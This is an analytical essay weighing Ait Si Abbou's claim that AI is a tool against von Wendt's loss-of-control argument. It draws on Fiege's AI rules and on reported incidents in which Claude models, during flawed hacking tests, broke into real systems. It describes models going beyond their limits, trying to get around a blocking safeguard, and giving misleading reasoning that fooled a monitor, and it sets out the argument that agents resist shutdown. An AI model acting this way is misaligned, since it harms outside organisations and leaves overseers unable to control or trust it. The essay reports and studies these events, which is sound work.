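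She came closer to the subject of control in *Ait Si Abbou* (Pucker, 2026), an interview for the Austrian business magazine *trend*. She said that people often sense when something is wrong, and that this human correction partly disappears with autonomous systems. She was explaining why companies need clean data, well-integrated systems and clear rules before they let agents make decisions. When Pucker remarked that many companies already want to use agents and asked whether this was too hasty in some cases, she said yes.

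## Her claim that AI is a tool, and the fear of losing control

Ait Si Abbou does not fear AI itself, mainly because she regards it as a tool. In the Deutsche Welle interview of November 2020, Bertam asked her what people can do when populists and autocrats use AI to abuse their power. "AI is just a tool," she answered, adding that people can use it for good or bad and that it is our responsibility to use it properly. She considers the risks severe when AI gets into the wrong hands, because digital technology reaches so many people.

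Her remedies were public education and existing laws and ethics. She wanted people to learn how fake news spreads and how online echo chambers mostly show users opinions they already hold. She also wanted them to use several media sources and question their own views, especially when everyone around them agrees. She said that the laws of the analogue world also apply in the digital one. She saw no need for a new digital ethics, as long as companies design their products according to the moral judgements people already make.

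This advice suits a democracy better than the autocracies Bertam had asked about. Voters who have learned to check sources are harder to deceive, but laws do little to restrain an autocrat who writes them, and media education does not protect dissidents from face recognition. Ait Si Abbou said only that existing laws applied, not that they were sufficient, and the EU has since passed a separate law for AI.

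Her answer combines three claims: AI has no purposes of its own, people cause the harm, and people can therefore prevent it. She did not state the third outright, but it would make little sense to hold people responsible for harm they could not avoid. All three hold when a fraudster uses AI to copy a young man's voice and cheat his grandmother. The fraud is the fraudster's aim, not the program's, and the police can arrest the fraudster.

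In other cases people cause a harm and still cannot stop it. In the nineteenth century, settlers released rabbits in Australia for hunting. The settlers were plainly to blame for the damage that followed, but within a few decades nobody could get rid of the rabbits. They could have prevented the damage only by foreseeing it and not releasing the rabbits.

### Fiege's five rules

At Fiege, Ait Si Abbou helped put the idea of responsible use into practice. Kumar, in *Fiege's five AI rules*, reports that the company based its rules on the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. Ait Si Abbou, then on the board, said Fiege would consider only applications that met all five rules. The article is undated but must have appeared before she left in May 2025. In its own published version of the rules, Fiege describes AI as a "neutral tool" whose impact depends on how responsibly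 the company uses it.

Suppose Fiege wants to buy software that assigns shifts in a warehouse. The rules would apply to it roughly as follows.

| Rule | What Fiege requires | In the warehouse | Main fear addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can understand and explain the system's decisions | A worker can find out why she keeps getting night shifts | Discrimination |
| Transparency | The company says openly where it uses AI | Staff know that software plans their shifts | Manipulation |
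| Fairness | The company finds and excludes wrong data and discriminatory methods | Managers check whether older workers get worse shifts | Discrimination |
| Data protection | The company obeys the law and its agreements on personal data | The software does not use sick notes without permission | Surveillance and manipulation |
| Robustness | The system withstands disruption and tampering | An intruder cannot rewrite the plan | Misuse |

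The fairness rule is hard to reconcile with calling AI "neutral". If software can discriminate because of the data it learned from, it favours some people before anyone at Fiege uses it, responsibly or not. Ait Si Abbou made this point herself in 2020.

The rules do not protect jobs. Fiege says it develops AI to support its employees, but shift-planning software could meet all five requirements and still replace the person who used to plan the shifts. The rules also barely cover control. Explainability helps people notice that something is wrong, but none of the five rules requires that someone be able to stop the system. Article 14 of the AI Act does require this for high-risk systems, for example through a stop button. Fiege may have thought the point too obvious to state, since it calls keeping people at the centre its most important premise.

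### From chatbots to agents

Ait Si Abbou repeated the tool argument in *From Beer to Binary*, an episode of the podcast AI Snacks with Romy & Roby that also dates from her time at Fiege. According to the show notes, she said that people should use AI to improve lives and society, and that technology should not advance for its own sake. This describes the tool's purpose but leaves open whether people can always keep it to that purpose.

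On 6 September 2025, the radio station 1LIVE held her live podcast at the IFA fair, which IFA Berlin announced with the question of whether listeners now have to doubt every image and every TikTok. In 2020 she advised people to tell reliable sources from suspicious ones. That advice is still sensible, but it is harder to follow now that anyone can produce a convincing fake in seconds.

In her most recent remarks, an interview that Pucker published on 13 July 2026, she called AI agents "the cherry on the cake". She said that in theory a company should build its data and computer systems before adding agents, but in reality companies do both at once. She recommended small, clearly limited uses, such as an agent that analyses contracts for the legal department, because such examples persuade managers and staff to keep investing. These limits also reduce the damage an agent can do, since one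 that can only read contracts cannot take money from a bank account.

She thinks some companies are too hasty with agents, but she also warned that companies that demand a watertight business case before releasing any money will be too slow. A manager who takes both warnings seriously has to move quickly while the foundations are unfinished, which is when people overlook mistakes.

Ait Si Abbou attributed wrong decisions by AI agents to bad data and poorly connected processes. This explanation fits her claim that AI is a tool, because people can clean up data and repair processes. It doesn't cover an agent that has good data and understands its task but completes it in a way nobody wanted.

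### Why a capable system might resist correction

Karl von Wendt worries about such agents. He earned a doctorate in AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels about the risks of AI under the name Karl Olsberg. He explains why he is worried in Heil's *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview in the technology assessment journal TATuP. In his view, people could lose control of an AI because it is more intelligent than they are, or because it has spread through computer networks like a virus.

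Von Wendt starts his argument with how hard it is to get a building contractor to do exactly what one wants. The client may explain the job badly, the contractor may want to save effort, and some defects only appear years later. He thinks all of these problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand a contractor and cannot take it to court.

Von Wendt generalises from the online shop, where the agent blocks its technician, and argues that avoiding a shutdown is useful for almost any goal, as are gaining influence and preventing people from changing the goal. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that if people forget to mention something they care about, an AI may push it to an extreme. For example, computing power helps with nearly every goal, so a system might build vast server farms and heat the planet. People could forbid that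 outcome, but von Wendt points out that when industrialisation began, nobody knew that carbon dioxide mattered.

The argument assumes that the system pursues its goal without limit, but not that it is malicious or conscious. Some goals, however, can be completed. A program that has to book a meeting room for Tuesday is finished once it has the room. Developers can also train systems to accept correction, although it is disputed whether such training would still work in a system much more capable than its developers. Heil called the whole possibility still very speculative, and von Wendt conceded that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the leading models of the time, did not make and pursue long-term plans.

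Von Wendt agrees with Ait Si Abbou about much of today's AI. His favourite example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shape of proteins. He says people could misuse it to develop biological weapons, but it will never develop intermediate goals or escape control. AlphaFold is a tool in her sense, and its dangers come from the people who use it. The two disagree only about general systems that can plan and act on almost any problem, which companies have since begun to sell as agents.

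### How Claude models broke into real systems

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has described a case in which such systems did real harm. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which appeared on 9 September according to Infosecurity Magazine, covers four incidents during hacking tests. In each test, a Claude model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, built by an outside partner, gave it access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

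In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public collection that programmers install code from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database.

People made several of the mistakes behind this. They misconfigured the test, gave the models false information about it, and did not say which systems were off limits. They also ran the models without the safeguards in customers' versions, as is usual in such tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

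Anthropic now considers another, earlier decision in training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It had exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting this. The company left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable.

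The models' own conduct was the other part of the problem. Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that they were on real systems and pursued the task recklessly. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about one percent of the steps in its written reasoning. At one point it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would not be acceptable, then concluded that this internet was probably a simulation.

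The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often, but continued about as often as before. It gave up publishing the software by that route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. An internal research model stopped once it had worked out that its surroundings were real, although it usually continued when the researchers replayed the situation.

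In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic had taken the milder view that the incidents were closer to operational failures. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The evidence still comes from the company that made the models, but Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR.

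### What each side can claim

Ait Si Abbou's view that AI is a tool explains much of this. People told the models to hack something, and Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Better training also seems to help. In a simulated version of the test, designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models.

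The incidents also fall short of what von Wendt fears. The models did not hide their actions, and a clear message could stop them. People could have switched them off at any time, but nobody did, even though the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. Nine in ten Germans want an emergency off-switch for AI, but one would not have helped here until somebody noticed a reason to use it.

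Von Wendt can claim that systems without any sign of malice did serious harm because they pursued a poorly limited task too persistently. Mythos 5 also showed a mild form of the resistance he describes. When the researchers replayed the incident with a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, the model often tried similar actions to get around it, though the safeguard usually blocked those too. *Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* (2026), published on the blog of the German peace research institute PRIF, describes incidents at OpenAI and Google comparable to Anthropic's. It treats them as a basic problem of control, since all these systems acted in ways their operators had not intended.

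The case also exposes a weakness in the rule that AI must be explainable. Mythos 5 explained its actions in plain language, but the explanations were wrong, and they misled one of the AI systems Anthropic uses to monitor for dangerous behaviour. That system flagged only about one percent of the model's actions, but about half of them once the researchers had removed the model's reasoning. A logistics company that asks its software for reasons would be less able than Anthropic to spot false ones. Fiege's robustness rule would not have helped much either, because it concerns disruption and manipulation, and nobody had tampered with these models.

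The best defence of Ait Si Abbou's claim is that humans also design an AI's training and deployment. Claude became reckless through exercises and rewards that people chose, and people decided which version to release. Engineers likewise choose a car's brakes, and a car with bad brakes is still a tool for which the manufacturer is responsible. The argument is convincing about blame, because it would be absurd for a company to excuse a break-in by saying that its model had decided to commit it.

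But AI developers cannot calculate how a model will behave the way engineers can with brakes. They reward results and hope that the right habits develop. PRIF Blog compares this with a child who gets a reward for every good grade and discovers that copying the answers earns good grades too. The adults wanted the child to learn, but their reward encouraged cheating. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definite cause. It says that making future, extremely powerful models reliably follow human intentions is an unsolved technical challenge.

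The reply therefore keeps the claim that people cause the harm, but only by weakening the claim that they can prevent it. They can prevent it only if they learn to train such systems reliably, or don't build them until they have. Accepting the reply also means accepting that AI can be dangerous in the right hands, since Anthropic was testing its models for safety when they broke into other people's systems. Familiar ethics at the design stage was not enough, because everyone involved already knew that breaking into a stranger's database is wrong, and the difficulty was getting the model to act accordingly.

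Von Wendt proposes that developers stop work on general systems until people know how to control them, and that the money go to specialised systems such as AlphaFold. This too would be a design decision, so it is consistent with the argument that AI is a tool.
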